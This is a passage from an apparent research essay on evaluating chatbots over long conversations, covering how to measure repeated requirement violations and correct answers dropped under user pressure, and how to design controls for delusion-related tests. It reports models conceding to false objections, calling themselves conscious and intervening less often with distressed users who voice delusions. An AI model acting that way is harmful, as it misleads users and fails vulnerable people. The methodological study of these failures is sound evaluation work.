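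The higher rates in the right-hand column are weak evidence that models get worse as a conversation goes on. A model fails a check there if any of its replies breaks the requirement, and each check covers about 2.4 replies on average. If a model broke a requirement in 30.8% of replies, independently each time, it would fail up to 59% of such checks without getting worse. Only Claude Opus 4.6 fails more often than these extra chances could explain, and the mix of requirements also differs between the two tests. The "clean opening" refers to ChatGPT's first reply, so the tested model may have broken the requirement at the first turn.

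A smaller experiment avoids that last problem by following each model from its own first reply. A language model playing the user continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, seeing only the conversation so far and not the requirements. The tested model broke a requirement again in 82.4% of cases where its first reply had broken it, and broke it later in 45.9% of cases where its first reply had not.

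The first reply therefore helps predict later behaviour, since the risk of a later violation is 1.8 times as high after a bad one. But a clean first reply doesn't guarantee clean later ones, and nearly half were followed by a violation within three exchanges. Some of those clean first replies were probably lucky, because the test uses only requirements that at least one of a few older models had already broken on the same message.

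### A correct answer dropped under pressure

Suppose a user asks a model a factual question and gets the right answer. The user then insists that the answer is wrong, and after two or three objections the model agrees. The harm is a change between two replies, as the first premise requires, and the user never asked for a wrong answer. But a tester still needs a single-turn baseline, because without the first answer they can't distinguish a model that gave up a correct answer from one that was wrong from the start.

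In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model first answers 80 correctly. The user then disputes every correct answer and defends every wrong one. The model abandons 24 of its 80 correct answers for wrong ones, but still corrects 6 of its 20 wrong answers. Accuracy falls 18 points, from 80% to 62%, although the model abandoned 30% of its correct answers. A tester who recorded only the final accuracy could not calculate either the drop or the share of correct answers abandoned.

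Some answers would have changed without any pressure. The tester can estimate how many by asking the same question again in the same conversation, without objecting. If 8 of the 80 right answers become wrong in that version, the pressure accounts for about 16 of the 24 changes, or 20% of the originally correct answers. A model should change its answer when it is wrong and the user is right, so a fair test reports changes in both directions.

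*EUDAIMONIA* cites Hong and colleagues (2025) as showing that models often adopt the user's view under sustained pressure. Its own 45.9%, like the 30% in the example, counts only cases in which the first reply was good. Nicholls and colleagues asked GPT-4o about consciousness with no history, and it replied that it had none. Given 116 turns of conversation with a user who believed otherwise, it called itself "an emergent mind". But GPT-4o hadn't written those turns, and the chatbot in them had already claimed to be conscious, so the reversal may owe more to those claims than to pressure from the user.

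### Controls that don't name the harm

The argument works against the plain request and anything built from it. Repeating "convince me that this book is about me" 50 times, or adding an attack technique, would not make it any more like what the reader in the example wrote. But a comparison doesn't have to start from a message that names the harm. A tester can keep what the user really says late in the conversation and change what comes before it:

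| Control | What it isolates | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Same late message, no history | The effect of the whole history | Nicholls and colleagues, with 12 messages that make sense alone |
| Neutral history of equal length | The effect of what the history contains, apart from its length | Husieva and Alvarez, with filler turns before harmful requests; in part, Peart and colleagues |
| History written by another model | Differences in how models respond to the same conversation | Nicholls and colleagues; *DelusionEval*; *EUDAIMONIA* |
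| Simulated user who does not escalate | The effect of the user's escalation | In part, Aquilina and colleagues |

The no-history control has the same weakness here as the last-message control has for harmful requests, because many late messages mean little on their own. Nicholls and colleagues used four further messages, which presupposed the whole story, only with the full history.

A neutral history would resolve the main uncertainty in both the Lee experiment and *DelusionEval*. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer about medication 10% of the time with no history, 15% after 116 turns about gardening, and 40% after 116 turns about the simulation. Length would then account for 5 points of the rise and content for 25. Peart and colleagues came close to this test by including an everyday conversation, but they compared it with a version that spread the warning signs out, not with a history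 full of delusions.

When another model has written the conversation history, every tested model responds to the same text, but some of them might never have let the conversation get that far. The test therefore measures whether a model can recover from a bad conversation, not whether it would have got into one. Mehta and colleagues argue that recovery deserves its own test because chatbots will inevitably produce some harmful replies. In the Lee experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 recovered well, often by taking responsibility for the earlier replies as if they had written them.

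In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran 16-turn conversations between six models and simulated users based on 30 invented people. Each person had two versions with the same opening turns. Both versions became more distressed and expressed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others in the last four turns, but only one also expressed a delusion, such as a belief that the suffering had a spiritual purpose.

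Some models directed the user to help much less often when the user had a delusion. OLMo-3-7B did so at least once during the last four turns in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B the rates were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when there was a delusion. When the researchers had the weaker models rate the user's distress before replying, the ratings were at least moderate almost as often in the delusional conversations as in the others, so these models hadn't simply missed the distress.

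Distress rises in both versions, so the control removes the escalating belief but not all of the escalation. The simulated users also react to what the model says, so the paired conversations diverge after the opening turns, and some of the gap between the versions may come from that divergence. Aquilina and colleagues suggest replaying frozen histories to deal with this problem in their tests of different instructions to the model, and the same method would work here.

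Frozen histories would also let a tester check directly whether the chatbot is staying consistent with its own earlier replies. The tester could take a delusional conversation, keep every user message, and replace the chatbot's agreeable replies with ones that gently disagree. If the chatbot then answered the same late message much more safely, its earlier agreement would be part of the cause of the original, less safe reply.
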